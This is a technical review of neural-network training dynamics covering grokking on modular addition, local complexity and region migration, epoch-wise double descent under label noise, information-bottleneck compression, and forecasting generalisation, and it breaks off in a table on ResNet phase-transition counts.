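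Both changes alter how the network rescales its vectors, which could affect the count directly. Sun, Chen and colleagues found a more targeted method in a small GPT-2: they gave each attention head its own learned bias and left the rest of the network unchanged. Massive activations disappeared, and the network performed as well as the standard version. But they had found massive activations only on GPT-2's first token, so researchers would still need to show that the method works where large activations appear on every token.

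Two existing results fit the proposed cause. Without weight decay, the largest activation in the seven-billion-parameter model reached 12,275, more than three times its usual size, which could help explain how a second descent occurs without weight decay. Batch normalisation would interfere with the mechanism. If an activation has the same large value for every example in a batch, it adds a constant to each neuron's sum across the batch, and subtracting the batch mean removes that constant. Layer normalisation, which transformers use, doesn't subtract a batch mean, and Fahradyan and colleagues observed late robustness with it.

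### Networks without residual connections

The strongest evidence against large activations as a general cause is that boundaries still migrated in the original experiments' fully connected and convolutional networks, which had no residual connections to carry a large activation forward.

Fahradyan and colleagues trained an eight-layer network without residual connections on MNIST and found large activations in the first layer that gradually faded in later layers. They conclude that these activations spread mainly through residual connections. They also measured the network's local complexity and accuracy under attack, but discuss only the activations.

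In the plain MNIST networks of Humayun and colleagues, boundaries from deeper layers migrated most. If large activations fade in those layers, something else must keep the boundaries away from the images. The layer's input vector could stay long without any one activation dominating it, or changes to the weights and biases could move the boundaries. In the first layer, the inputs are fixed pixel values, so only changes to the weights and biases can move a boundary away from an image. Recording each layer's input length, weights and biases, and number of nearby boundaries throughout training would show which changes first.

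## Modular addition: whether falling complexity marks the start of generalisation

In the image networks, ordinary test accuracy had mostly levelled off before local complexity fell, so we can't tell from those runs whether the fall marks the start of generalisation. Modular addition is a better case because test accuracy rises late and researchers know which algorithm the network ends up using, so they can compare a general measure of complexity with the network's actual progress.

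### The task and the late rise

In modular addition with modulus p = 97, the answer to x + y is the remainder after dividing the sum by 97, so 90 + 10 gives 3. The network trains on some of the 97 × 97 = 9,409 possible sums and has to predict the answers to the rest. It receives the numbers as arbitrary symbols, with nothing to indicate that 90 comes just before 91, so it can learn their order only from the training sums.

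Power and colleagues, who first reported grokking on tables of this kind, also found that networks with smaller training sets needed more training to generalise. Tian, Al-Ars and colleagues (*Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking*, 2026) repeated the addition experiment with a two-layer transformer trained on a random half of the table. The network got every training sum right after about 1,000 steps. Its training loss then kept falling, from about 0.002 to 0.0002, by which time it got nearly 99% of the held-out sums right.

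### The algorithm and its three stages

Nanda and colleagues could divide training into memorisation, circuit formation and cleanup because they had worked out how a one-layer transformer does the addition. It places each number x on a circle, at the angle 2πkx/97, where the whole number k is a frequency. Adding y is then a rotation, and going all the way round takes care of the remainder. The network obtains the combined angle with identities such as cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b. It then scores each candidate answer c by adding up

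cos(2πk(x + y − c)/97)

over several frequencies. The right answer scores 1 at every frequency.

With a single frequency, the right answer scores only slightly higher than the best wrong one. An answer that is wrong by 1 scores 0.998 at k = 1 but −0.85 at k = 40, and using both frequencies widens the gap between the right answer and the best wrong one from 0.002 to 0.13. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) studies the same circular features in a two-layer fully connected network, so they don't depend on the transformer design.

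After identifying the key frequencies, Nanda and colleagues defined two measures of progress. The restricted loss is calculated from only the parts of the output at those frequencies, and it falls as the circuit for general addition forms. The excluded loss is calculated with those parts removed, so it indicates how well the network could still answer from memory. It rises as the network comes to depend on the general circuit and the memorised answers disappear.

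In *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking*, Mehendale and Chopra (2026) timed both losses in 29 runs of a similar transformer, trained on 30% of the table for p = 97. Every run had memorised its training sums by step 250. The grokking onset, which they define as the first step with 95% test accuracy, came between steps 6,500 and 21,000. On average, circuit formation, dated by the halfway point of the restricted loss's fall, came 1,966 steps before the onset, and cleanup, dated by the halfway point of the excluded loss's rise, came 1,026 steps before it.

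| Steps from the onset | Test accuracy | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3,000 | 15.7% | 2.09 | 4.8 |
| −500 | 82.4% | 0.26 | 16.6 |
| 0 | 96.9% | 0.12 | 16.2 |
| +3,000 | 100.0% | 0.12 | 18.4 |

Giving all 97 answers equal probability would produce a loss of ln 97, about 4.57. Three thousand steps before the onset, the loss using only the key frequencies was already much lower than that, although the network got only 16% of the held-out sums right.

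The lead is shorter than these dates suggest, because test accuracy reaches 95% only near the end of its rise. It was already about 60% some 700 to 1,000 steps before the onset. Measured between halfway points, the restricted loss led test accuracy by about 1,000 steps and the excluded loss barely led it. Networks with different starting weights can settle on different frequencies, so both losses are easiest to compute after training.

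### How steady progress produces a sudden rise

According to *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), the general algorithm forms smoothly, but noise from the memorised solution obscures it until a critical point during cleanup. A small calculation shows how sharp the resulting rise can be.

Suppose the general algorithm adds g to the score of the right answer, while the memorised one adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation 1 to the score of each of the 96 wrong answers. The network is right if g is larger than all 96 noise values, which has probability Φ(g)⁹⁶, where Φ(g) is the probability that a single noise value is below g.

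| Signal g | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.1% |
| 2 | 11% |
| 3 | 88% |
| 4 | 99.7% |

If g grows at a constant rate, accuracy stays near zero for a long time and then rises mostly between g = 2 and g = 3. Cleanup has the same effect by reducing the noise. Halving the noise when g is 1.5 is equivalent to doubling g to 3, so it raises accuracy from 0.1% to 88%. A sudden rise in accuracy therefore doesn't require a sudden change in the weights.

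### Straighter functions and shorter descriptions

The restricted and excluded losses can be computed only after someone has worked out the network's algorithm. Liu, Zhong and Tegmark (2023), in *Grokking as Compression*, proposed a more general measure, the linear mapping number, which extends the counting of linear regions to networks with smooth activations. They compute it in three steps.

1. Move from one example to another in 20 equal steps and record the network's outputs. Fit a straight line to each output and average the r² values, the share of each output's variation that its line explains.
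2. Arrange these averages for all pairs of examples in a square matrix. Take the absolute sizes of its eigenvalues and divide them by their total to get shares λᵢ.
3. Compute the entropy S = −Σ λᵢ log₂ λᵢ. The linear mapping number is 2 to the power of S.

With two examples, an r² of 1 gives a linear mapping number of 1, and an r² of 0 gives 2. An r² of 0.5 gives shares of 0.75 and 0.25, so the number is about 1.75.

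Liu and colleagues trained fully connected networks on 80% of the addition table modulo 31. They measured the linear mapping number from the first hidden layer to the output. The untrained network was close to linear. It was more complex just after memorisation, at step 200, and simpler again just after generalisation, at step 7,600. The number then levelled off. Measured from the second hidden layer, it levelled off soon after memorisation and did not reflect the later simplification.

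They describe the fall in complexity as compression before generalisation. But they observed it over a period that lasts until test accuracy reaches 100%, which includes the whole rise in accuracy. During this period complexity had a roughly linear relationship with test loss, as one would expect if it fell while test performance improved rather than beforehand.

The linear mapping number can also fall after a network has fully generalised. Liu and colleagues trained a network on five-digit XOR, which adds each pair of binary digits modulo 2. After the network had generalised, the number rose briefly and fell again, with turning points at 15 and 20. They suggest that the network was switching between three and four cases per digit, depending on whether it treated (0, 1) and (1, 0) as the same case. Test accuracy was already 100%, so this late fall couldn't have marked the start of generalisation.

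In *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking*, DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues (2024) measure complexity by how briefly they can describe the weights. The ideal measure is the length of the shortest program that produces the weights. This cannot be computed in general, but the size of a compressed file gives an upper limit. Trained weights contain a lot of leftover randomness, so they first simplify the weights, keeping the change in training loss below a tolerance ε, then compress them and record the file size.

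The compressed size rose during memorisation, peaked at its end, and fell as test accuracy improved. Without regularisation (additions to training that discourage complicated solutions), the compressed size stayed high and the networks never generalised. This comparison with failed runs is useful, but it doesn't isolate complexity as the cause. DeMoss and colleagues designed their own regularisation method to push networks towards simple weights, so the method may lower complexity directly. Regularisation also isn't always necessary, since Mehendale and Chopra trained a fully connected network with squared error that generalised late without weight decay.

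Unlike local complexity, description length has a proven link to test error. If a network has description length K and n training examples, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

test error ≤ training error + √[(K + 2 log K + log(1/δ)) / 2n].

With 4,705 training sums, about half the table for p = 97, the square root in the bound is below 1 only when the description length K is less than about 9,400 bits, or 1.2 kilobytes. At larger K, the bound allows any test error. A shorter description tightens the bound, but the bound doesn't predict when test error will fall.

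### Rank falls during the rise or after it

Effective rank applies the same entropy calculation to a weight matrix's singular values, which measure how strongly the matrix stretches each of its independent directions. Two equal singular values give an effective rank of 2, and values of 3 and 1 give about 1.75.

In Mehendale and Chopra's transformer, the effective rank of the weights entering the fully connected block fell twice. The first drop, to about 60% of the starting value, happened in the first 4,000 steps as weight decay removed the random starting weights. This drop occurred whether or not the run later grokked, so a fall in rank was not a reliable sign that generalisation had started.

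The second drop stayed close to the grokking onset, whether the onset came early or late. It started about 1,900 steps before the onset, when test accuracy was already 34% on average, and was steepest about 900 steps after it. Whether the drop came before the onset depends on how onset is defined. The drop began before test accuracy reached 95%, but in 28 of 29 runs it began after test accuracy first reached 10%.

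In the fully connected network trained with squared error, the effective rank rose slightly during memorisation, from 114.6 to about 116. In all 15 runs, it began to fall only after the onset of generalisation, on average 6,400 steps later, so the fall came far too late to mark the start of the rise in test accuracy.

Seven transformers memorised the training set without generalising. Their effective rank fell by only 15% to 23% after step 4,000, compared with 60% in the runs that grokked. But six of the seven had weaker weight decay, which could itself reduce the fall. Only the seventh had the same settings as the runs that grokked.

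The number of directions a network needs can also fall without the network's function becoming simpler. After the onset in the fully connected network, the number of first-layer directions needed to preserve 99% of test accuracy fell from 110 to 65, while the number needed to keep the outputs within 10% of their original values stayed at about 122. The margin between the correct answer's score and the highest wrong answer's score had grown more than fourfold, so Mehendale and Chopra could remove more directions before any prediction changed.

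In the transformer, the stricter count for the weights entering the fully connected block did fall, from 28 to 16 over the 3,000 steps before the onset. It fell at about the same time as excluded loss rose, which suggests that cleanup simplifies the computation while accuracy is rising.

### Forcing simplicity from the start

If lower rank causes grokking, imposing it from the start should make grokking happen earlier. Mehendale and Chopra tested this by writing a weight matrix as a product of two matrices with a small inner dimension, which limits its rank. They compared each rank-limited network with a control that also used a product of two matrices, but without the rank limit.

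Capping the weights entering the transformer's fully connected block at 32 directions hardly changed the onset, which came at 14,350 steps compared with 14,100 for the control. Caps of 24 and 16 delayed it, and some runs failed. Capping the embedding, the matrix that turns each number into a vector, stopped 15 of 20 runs from grokking, even though a finished network needs only about eight directions there.

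In the fully connected network, writing the first layer as a product moved the onset from about 12,500 steps to 1,700, even without a cap on its rank. Adding a cap of 64 directions then delayed the onset to 2,450 steps. The uncapped product was an essential control, because comparing the capped network with the original one would have wrongly suggested that low rank speeds up grokking.

These experiments make it unlikely that low rank is enough to trigger grokking. They are less informative about cleanup, because a cap restricts the network the whole time it is learning a solution and doesn't specifically target memorised answers. Removing those answers at the right time could still complete the rise in accuracy, as in the noise calculation.

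Mehendale and Chopra also tested whether a measure of how closely the network's weights resemble single waves could give early warning of grokking. The measure rose before the onset of grokking in nearly every successful transformer run, but it also rose in all seven transformers that never grokked and in all five fully connected networks trained on random labels. A rise is therefore not a good predictor of grokking, although it would have looked like one if only the successful runs had been examined.

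### Bends and loops

Humayun and colleagues measured local complexity in the fully connected layers of a transformer trained on modular addition. They report region migration during grokking, so local complexity fell as test accuracy rose, but this doesn't show that the fall came early enough to predict the rise.

Humayun and colleagues connect the fall in local complexity to cleanup. They call the set of neurons active within one linear region a circuit, so fewer boundaries near an input mean fewer circuits there. Nanda and colleagues instead use "circuit" to mean a mechanism that handles every sum in the table. The two kinds of simplification could happen together, but neither implies the other. If Humayun and colleagues are right, local complexity should fall as the excluded loss rises, and measuring both in the same runs would test this.

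Sun, Mo and colleagues (2026), in *A Topological Signature of Learning under Noisy Labels*, measured loops among the network's internal activations for 300 held-out sums. Their method treats each sum's activations as a point, connects points within a certain distance of each other, and gradually increases that distance. Total persistence adds up the gaps between the distances at which each loop forms and fills in. For example, the corners of a square with sides of length 1 form a loop at distance 1. The loop fills in at distance √2, when the diagonals connect, so it contributes about 0.41.

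Two-layer transformers were trained on modular addition and multiplication with p = 97 and p = 113, three times for each combination of operation and p. Total persistence was lower after grokking than before in ten of the twelve runs, and rose by 3.7 and 4.5 in the other two. The average change across all twelve was −35.2.

This comparison uses averages from before and after the rise in accuracy, so it can't show which change came first. It also starts after memorisation, so it can't show whether persistence had risen earlier. The fall may reflect a change in scale rather than shape, because doubling every activation doubles total persistence, and Sun and colleagues haven't shown that the fall remains after correcting for scale. It's also unclear whether total persistence should rise or fall when a network generalises. The general algorithm arranges numbers in circles, which are loops, so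 a network might lose many small accidental loops while gaining a few large ones.

### A split that prevents grokking

The ideal comparison would be a run that differs from a grokking run only in its outcome. Tian and colleagues came close by changing only which sums went into the training set. Addition gives the same answer in either order, so 3 + 8 and 8 + 3 are mirror images. When a random half of the sums is used for training, about half of the held-out sums have their mirror image in the training set. Tian and colleagues instead put both sums of each mirror pair in the same part of the split, which left 4,705 sums in one part and 4,704 in the other.

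Grokking no longer occurred, even though the network and training settings stayed the same. In ten runs with different random seeds and splits, accuracy on the held-out sums stayed low throughout 150,000 steps.

Two supposed signs of grokking still appeared. The training loss had a series of sudden spikes, which earlier work had associated with grokking, and some Fourier frequencies in the weights were stronger than others, though much less clearly than in a successful run. Neither sign is enough to predict generalisation. The weak frequency pattern is less of a problem for the restricted loss, which depends on whether the key frequencies give the right answers, not just on whether they stand out.

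Tian and colleagues attribute the failure to the amount of information in the training set. Once a network can exploit the symmetry, each training sum also gives the answer to its mirror image. They define coverage as the share of mirror pairs with at least one member in the training set. A random half covers about 75% of the pairs, whereas the symmetric half covers only 50%.

They then varied coverage by changing the size of a random training set and the number of mirror pairs that stayed together.

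| Change to the split | Complete grokking? | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| random 40% of the table | no | 0.637 |
| random 45% of the table | yes | 0.695 |
| half the table, 70% of pairs kept together | no | 0.648 |
| half the table, 60% of pairs kept together | yes | 0.680 |

The two experiments agree, which supports coverage as a better guide than the number of training sums. But the threshold can't be universal, because Mehendale and Chopra's transformer grokked in 29 of 30 runs after training on 30% of the table, and a random 30% has a coverage of only 0.508. They used a different transformer and strong weight decay, while Tian and colleagues used no weight decay. The experiment shows that the split can decide the outcome within a fixed amount of training, but a symmetric half might still produce grokking with other settings or after more steps.

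Tian and colleagues offer a broader explanation based on two sets of weights, those with low loss on the training sums and those with low loss on the held-out sums. Grokking occurs when training reaches the first set early and enters the overlap much later. They call a substantial difference between the two sets misalignment, and regard it as the root cause of grokking.

But the overlap consists of weights that fit the whole table, and these are essentially the same no matter how the table is divided. The symmetric split therefore leaves the solution in place but changes which other weights fit the training half, and so the route that training takes. To explain why training never reaches the overlap, Tian and colleagues add the further condition that the training set must contain enough information for the task. They leave a formal measure of that information to future work.

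They did not measure local complexity in these runs, and doing so would be a demanding test of whether its fall marks the start of generalisation. MNIST networks trained on random labels had already gone through a second descent without generalising, but their labels contained no rule to learn. With the symmetric split there is a rule, and the same network learns it when the training half is random. If local complexity fell in the same way under both splits, its fall could not mark the start of generalisation. If it fell only under the random split, it would distinguish the two cases, which the loss spikes did not, and its timing would then be worth measuring.

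## Label noise on CIFAR-10: the second descent of test error and the two-phase account

On modular addition, test accuracy rises once, long after the network has fitted its training sums. Large networks trained on photographs with some wrong labels can instead show epoch-wise double descent, in which test error falls, rises and then falls again during training. Several researchers have proposed that double descent, grokking and the late fall in complexity all come from one process.

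### Training with wrong labels

Nakkiran and colleagues trained ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 for 4,000 epochs after giving a fifth of the training images a random wrong label. These labels stayed fixed during training, so the network could memorise them. Test error, measured against the correct labels, fell at first, rose as the network came close to fitting all its training labels, and then fell again.

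The shape of the test error curve depended on the network's size. In a medium-sized network that could only just fit the training labels, test error reached a single minimum early in training. In networks too small to fit the labels, test error only fell. In large networks, double descent appeared with three optimisation methods and three step-size schedules, and the peak moved with the point of interpolation. With 10% wrong labels, test error could end below its first minimum, in which case stopping at the first rise would have produced a worse network.

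Without added label noise, Nakkiran and colleagues found no epoch-wise double descent in any setting where they looked for it, even where test error peaked at an intermediate model size.

| Network and task | Peak over model size, no wrong labels added | Epoch-wise double descent, no wrong labels added | Epoch-wise double descent, 10% or 20% wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | no | no | yes |
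| ResNet18, CIFAR-100 | yes | no | yes |
| Transformers, translation | yes | no | not tested |

Stephenson and Lee (2021), in *When and how epochwise double descent happens*, looked for the label-noise threshold by varying the share of wrong labels from 0 to 10% and averaging over ten random seeds. In ResNet18 of standard width or wider, double descent was strong when more than 2.5% of labels were wrong. They saw none below 2.5% at any width, and narrower networks showed little or none at any noise level.

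Nakkiran and colleagues nevertheless doubt that randomness in the labels is what matters. They would expect the same curve if a fixed rule, too complicated for the network to learn, decided which labels to change, even though the labels would then be predictable in principle. They regard wrong labels as a convenient way to make a task harder.

They didn't count switching boundaries, but all of their image networks used batch normalisation, which weakened or removed the second descent of local complexity in Humayun and colleagues' experiments. Test error may therefore be able to fall a second time in networks where local complexity does not.

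*Deep Double Descent via Smooth Interpolation* (2022) tracked the size of the Jacobian, which describes how steeply the outputs change with the input, in convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10 with 20% wrong labels. In networks wide enough to fit the training data, steepness went through a double descent during training, as test error did. The function therefore became gentler around the data late in training, but this could happen whether or not it lost bends.

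### Two components with different speeds

Nakkiran and colleagues attribute the peak in test error to interpolation, which a large network reaches as longer training raises its effective model complexity. In *Early Stopping in Deep Networks*, Heckel and Yilmaz (2020) propose instead that parts of the model learn at different speeds, that each part has its own fall and rise in error, and that test error is the sum.

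One component's error at time t can be written as

b²e^(−2λt) + s²(1 − e^(−λt))².

The first term is the error from what the component has not yet learned. It starts at b² and shrinks at a rate set by λ. The second term is the error from fitting noise, and it grows towards s². Their sum falls until e^(−λt) reaches s²/(b² + s²), then rises.

Take two independent components, both with b² = 1. The fast one has λ = 1 and s² = 0.5, and the slow one has λ = 0.01 and s² = 0.05. Rounded separately, their errors are:

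| t | Fast component | Slow component | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 1.1 | 0.33 | 0.98 | 1.31 |
| 4 | 0.48 | 0.92 | 1.41 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 0.16 | 0.66 |
| 300 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.55 |

The fast component reaches its minimum at about t = 1.1. It then fits noise faster than the slow component improves, so the total rises. By t = 4 the fast component has almost stopped changing, and the slow component's improvement brings the total down again. These two turns, and a third near t = 304 that adds only 0.002, occur without any change in the rules of the dynamics. A double descent alone is therefore not evidence that training has stages.

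Heckel and Yilmaz prove that a step-by-step version of this formula closely approximates the test error of linear regression when there are many more training examples than features. A feature's learning speed is roughly its step size times its variance, so features that vary widely across the data are learned first. Their formula has the same noise term for every feature. If both components in the example had s² = 0.5, the total would fall to 0.83 near t = 110 and then rise again to 1.0 with very long training.

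This result shows that epoch-wise double descent can occur without interpolation or changes in local complexity, although both often accompany it. The linear model has far more noisy training examples than parameters, so it can't fit them exactly. Its output has no bends, so its local complexity is zero throughout training.

Stephenson and Lee's results on photographs fit the same explanation. They trained ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 with 20% wrong labels, after removing the directions along which the images vary least, which a linear model would learn most slowly. When they kept 100 or fewer of the 3,072 directions, epoch-wise double descent disappeared.

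### Changing the step sizes

If different speeds cause the double descent, matching the speeds should remove it. In the worked example, slowing the fast component to λ = 0.0036 moves its minimum to about t = 304, when the slow component also reaches its minimum. The total then falls once, to 0.38, which is lower than both minima of the original curve, and rises once. Heckel and Yilmaz prove that in their linear model, early stopping achieves the lowest possible error only when all the minima coincide.

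They then tried this on two image networks trained on CIFAR-10 with 20% of the labels wrong. The first had four convolutional layers and one fully connected layer. At the start of training, the directions in which its predictions could change fastest depended mostly on the weights of the fully connected layer, so that layer would learn first. Giving that layer a smaller step size removed the second descent and lowered the best test error reached during training. For ResNet18, they reduced the step sizes in the later half of the layers, which also removed the double descent. The abstract of the published version of *Early Stopping in Deep Networks* uses the more cautious word "mitigating".

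A smaller experiment shows that double descent can occur without wrong labels. Heckel and Yilmaz trained a two-layer ReLU network on noiseless data from a linear rule. Test error showed double descent when both layers used the same step size, but not when the second layer's step size was 80 times smaller.

Changing the step sizes gives stronger evidence than finding a formula with the right shape, but it doesn't fully exclude Nakkiran and colleagues' explanation. A slower final layer may also delay the fitting of wrong labels, which would move or flatten a peak caused by interpolation.

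Measuring bias and variance separately also helps to distinguish the accounts. Bias is the error of the average prediction over many possible training sets, and variance is the spread of predictions around that average. In double descent over model size, variance typically rises and then falls. Heckel and Yilmaz found that variance in the five-layer network kept growing during training, so the second fall in test error must have come from falling bias, as it does in the worked example.

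Their theory of networks is less complete than these experiments. For two-layer networks, they prove only an upper bound on test error, and the proof needs a width that grows at least as fast as the tenth power of the number of training examples. For 100 examples, that is on the order of 10²⁰ neurons. They say the exponent can be improved. They have no theorem for the convolutional networks.

### Stages under an unchanging rule

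Training can also go through stages under a fixed rule, because the forces that dominate it can change. *On the Dynamics of Delayed Generalization in Linear Models* (Vedantam, Das and Lakshminarayanan, 2026) gives an example without wrong labels. They trained a linear classifier, with weights w and bias b, on two classes that a flat boundary through the origin separates perfectly.

Early in training, every example affects the bias. An example's loss shrinks exponentially as it moves further onto the correct side of the boundary, so eventually only the examples closest to the ideal boundary, called support vectors, affect the bias much. If one class has more of them, they push the bias away from its correct value of zero. The boundary lies |b|/‖w‖ from the origin, and ‖w‖ keeps growing slowly, so this distance eventually shrinks again.

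Accuracy on ordinary test points reached almost 100% within about 100 passes and stayed there, while accuracy on test points very close to the ideal boundary rose, dipped and recovered only after about 100,000 passes. Vedantam and colleagues divide this training into three phases but describe the transitions as gradual, with timing that depends on the chosen thresholds. Their evidence for the phases comes from measuring which examples drive the bias. The accuracy curve would have been poor evidence because its shape depended on the choice of test points.

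### Grokking as a mixture of speeds

Davies and colleagues extend the idea of different speeds to grokking. In their model, pattern i classifies a training example correctly with probability

pᵢ(t) = γᵢ / (1 + e^(−αᵢ(t − bᵢ))).

Here γ is the pattern's final success rate, α its speed and b the time of its fastest growth. A fourth parameter sets how well the pattern works on test data. They combine a fast heuristic that generalises well, a slightly slower pattern that overfits, and a much slower one that generalises well and eventually takes over. A strong heuristic produces double descent. A weak heuristic followed by a perfect slow pattern produces grokking. Changing only the final success rates of the heuristic and the slowest pattern turns one curve into the other.

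In the runs on division modulo 97, the network learns early on the heuristic that zero divided by anything is zero. This heuristic covers only one equation in 97, which explains why the early rise in test accuracy is so small. Accuracy on the remaining equations then drops below chance as the network overfits.

Three patterns with four adjustable numbers each can produce many curves, so reproducing two known shapes is weak evidence for a common cause. Davies and colleagues also predicted that, if model size acts like training time, grokking should occur as networks get larger. They trained transformers of different sizes for 400,000 steps each, and test accuracy rose only at sizes well above the one needed to fit the training data. This supports the parallel between size and time on modular division, but they ran no experiments on photographs with wrong labels.

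They also cite an experiment in which a network grokked sooner when its embedding had a larger step size than its later layers. This resembles the fix Heckel and Yilmaz found and suggests that unequal learning speeds matter in both cases.

In modular addition, cleanup removes the memorised answers, but this can't explain why test error falls for the second time in the large networks trained on wrong labels. Their training error stays near zero during that fall, so they must still reproduce the wrong labels they memorised.

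### Fast fitting and slow compression

de Mello Koch and Ghosh (2025), in *A Two-Phase Perspective on Deep Learning Dynamics*, make the broadest proposal. They argue that deep networks first fit their data quickly and then slowly discard irrelevant detail, and that grokking, double descent and a fall in information about the input are signs of this second phase.

They measured mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. They tracked how much information a layer's output T carries about the input X, written I(T;X), and about the correct answer Y, written I(T;Y). A fall in I(T;X) while I(T;Y) stays high would mean that the layer's output keeps the information relevant to the answer and loses other detail about the input.

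Their networks were two-layer transformers, trained for a million steps without weight decay. One task was division modulo 96, and the other was the multiplication table of S₅, the group of 120 ways to rearrange five objects. On division, training error vanished at about 5,000 steps. I(T;X) peaked, test error began its second descent and generalisation began between 1,000 and 10,000 steps. Generalisation was complete at about 100,000 steps, when the information measures also stopped changing. On S₅, the peak in I(T;X), the second descent and the start of generalisation all came at around 100,000 steps, and the information measures settled between 100,000 and a million.

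The agreement is only between rough step counts read from logarithmic plots, without error bars. It also rests on fewer independent observations than it seems to, because test accuracy and test error come from the same predictions on the same examples and should improve at about the same time. The informative coincidence is between test performance and I(T;X), on two related tasks.

The definition of the first phase also shifts. In their introduction, de Mello Koch and Ghosh say that compression starts when training accuracy becomes perfect. For S₅ they instead match the start of compression to the start of generalisation, and they describe fitting and generalisation there as well separated. If the network had fitted its training data long before step 100,000, compression began with generalisation rather than at the end of fitting, so I(T;X) would give no early warning of generalisation.

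They discuss local complexity and the linear mapping number, but they didn't measure complexity or train on wrong labels. They treat both quantities as falling during training, although both rose during memorisation in the original experiments. They also suggest that the number of linear regions can fall when boundaries stop crossing, leave the relevant part of input space, or merge. For example, two crossing lines make four regions, but they make three if they no longer cross and two if they coincide. Region migration doesn't require any of these changes, since boundaries can move from the images to the decision boundary without reducing the number of regions.

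### The dispute over the information bottleneck

Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017) gave an earlier two-phase account in *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*. They reported a short fitting phase, in which a layer gains information about both the input X and the label Y, and a long compression phase, in which it loses information about the input. They drew on information bottleneck theory, under which a good representation T minimises I(T;X) − βI(T;Y), where β sets the weight on predictive information. They argued that the random noise from training on small batches drives compression, and that compression helps networks generalise.

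Saxe and colleagues (2018) replied in *On the Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning* that the compression came mainly from the activation function. The original researchers used tanh, which flattens out at −1 and 1, and estimated information by sorting activations into bins. The problem can be shown with a one-weight neuron that receives four equally likely inputs, −2, −1, 1 and 2, and whose outputs are sorted into bins of width 0.2.

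| Activation | Weight | Outputs | Estimated information about the input |
|---|---|---|---|
| tanh | 0.5 | −0.76, −0.46, 0.46, 0.76 | 2 bits |
| tanh | 3 | −1.00, −1.00, 1.00, 1.00 | 1 bit |
| ReLU | 0.5 | 0, 0, 0.5, 1 | 1.5 bits |
| ReLU | 3 | 0, 0, 3, 6 | 1.5 bits |

With tanh, a larger weight pushes pairs of outputs into the same bin, so the estimate halves even though the exact outputs still differ. With ReLU, the estimate doesn't change.

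Saxe and colleagues found a compression phase in tanh networks but generally not in ReLU networks. Compression and generalisation could each occur without the other. Compression also appeared when they trained on all the data at once, which removes the noise that was supposed to cause it. Networks did compress the parts of an input that are irrelevant to the task, but they did so while fitting the data, not in a separate later phase.

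These results rule out compression as a general requirement for generalisation. They don't directly explain the curves of de Mello Koch and Ghosh, whose networks used GELU, which flattens out on only one side. But de Mello Koch and Ghosh don't describe how they estimated mutual information or discuss the reply, so it's hard to tell whether their layers lost information or their activations merely changed scale relative to the estimator's resolution.

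### Complexity on training and test inputs

In *Deep Learning Through A Telescoping Lens*, Jeffares, Curth and van der Schaar (2024) measure complexity separately on training and test inputs. This offers a way to describe a network that keeps its memorised labels but improves on test data.

They approximate each small training step as a linear change and add up the steps. With squared error, this makes every prediction a weighted sum of the training labels, plus a term that depends on the network's starting predictions. The number of effective parameters for a set of inputs is the number of training examples times the sum of the squared weights, averaged over those inputs. With 1,000 training examples, a model that copies the label of the nearest example has a single weight of 1 for each prediction, so it uses 1,000 effective parameters. A model that averages 100 labels has 100 weights of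 0.01, so it uses 10.

Jeffares and colleagues trained ReLU networks of increasing width to tell cats from dogs in CIFAR-10. As width grew, the number of effective parameters on training images kept rising. On test images, it fell once the networks were wider than they needed to be to interpolate the training data, and test error fell too. The widest networks therefore made more complex predictions on training images than on test images.

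The same gap between effective parameters on training and test inputs opened during training in two grokking experiments, one on MNIST with enlarged starting weights and one on a regression task. In both, it opened as test error kept improving after the training fit was perfect. In the regression task, the weights grow late in training, so shrinking weights can't explain the improvement. In further runs, the gap opened later when generalisation came later.

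This is a better common description than "compression", since it doesn't require the network to forget anything, but it doesn't establish a common cause. Jeffares and colleagues studied double descent over width and grokking over time, so they didn't test whether the gap opens during the second descent of test error in a single run with wrong labels. The measure would be useful for forecasting because it doesn't need test labels, but it needs the gradients for every training and test example at every step. To keep the approximation accurate on MNIST, they also had to use a smaller step size, which made the grokking less extreme.

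Effective parameters and local complexity can also give different pictures of where a network is complex. Late in the grokking runs, effective parameters were higher on training inputs than on test inputs. During the second descent in the MNIST run of Humayun and colleagues, training images had fewer boundaries nearby than test images did. The two results are compatible because effective parameters reflect how a prediction depends on the training labels, while local complexity reflects how it depends on the input. A wrongly labelled image can lie in a wide linear region even when the network's prediction there depends almost entirely on that one label.

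## ResNets and small transformers: forecasting generalisation from earlier training

Most of the evidence about timing so far comes from finished runs, in which the researchers already knew when performance had improved. Forecasters must make predictions during training, so they cannot use some ways of dating a signal, such as its halfway point, which is unknown until the signal has stopped changing.

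### What a forecast has to include

*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026) sets out rules for testing such predictions. The forecaster may raise only one alarm per run, and an alarm after the event scores zero. The false-alarm rate is the share of runs without the event that still trigger an alarm. Howe chooses thresholds that keep this rate at or below 5% on one set of runs, then scores them on other runs.

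Some runs without the event fail only because training stopped too soon, so an alarm in such a run may be right. Runs that can't succeed, because the researcher has removed something the network needs, are more informative. The test needs many of them, because a rule with no false alarms in ten runs could still have a true false-alarm rate as high as 26%, at the usual 95% confidence level. It takes 59 runs without a false alarm to bring that limit below 5%.

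A forecast should also be more accurate than forecasts that need less computation. The simplest is the average time to generalisation in earlier runs with the same settings. Others could use the current loss and the size of the weights, which take almost no computation to record, or the learning rate and network depth, which are known before training starts.

### Counting jumps in class separability

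Jithendrakumar (2026), in *Phase Transition Frequency as a Training-Time Predictor of Test Accuracy in ResNets*, counted abrupt changes in how well a network separates its classes. The study covers 75 runs of ResNet-18, ResNet-50 and ResNet-101, which all started from weights trained on ImageNet. Separability at a layer is

S = B / (W + B),

where B is the spread between the class averages and W is the spread of examples within their classes. It is close to 1 when each class forms a tight cluster far from the others.

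Jithendrakumar measured S in four blocks of the network every five epochs. A "phase transition" occurs when S in at least one block changes by more than 5% of its starting value from one measurement to the next. For example, if S starts at 0.40, a change from 0.50 to 0.53 counts because 0.03 is 7.5% of 0.40.

| Test data | Runs | Average count (ResNet-18, 50, 101) | Average accuracy (same order) | Correlation of count and accuracy | Correlation with architecture held fixed |
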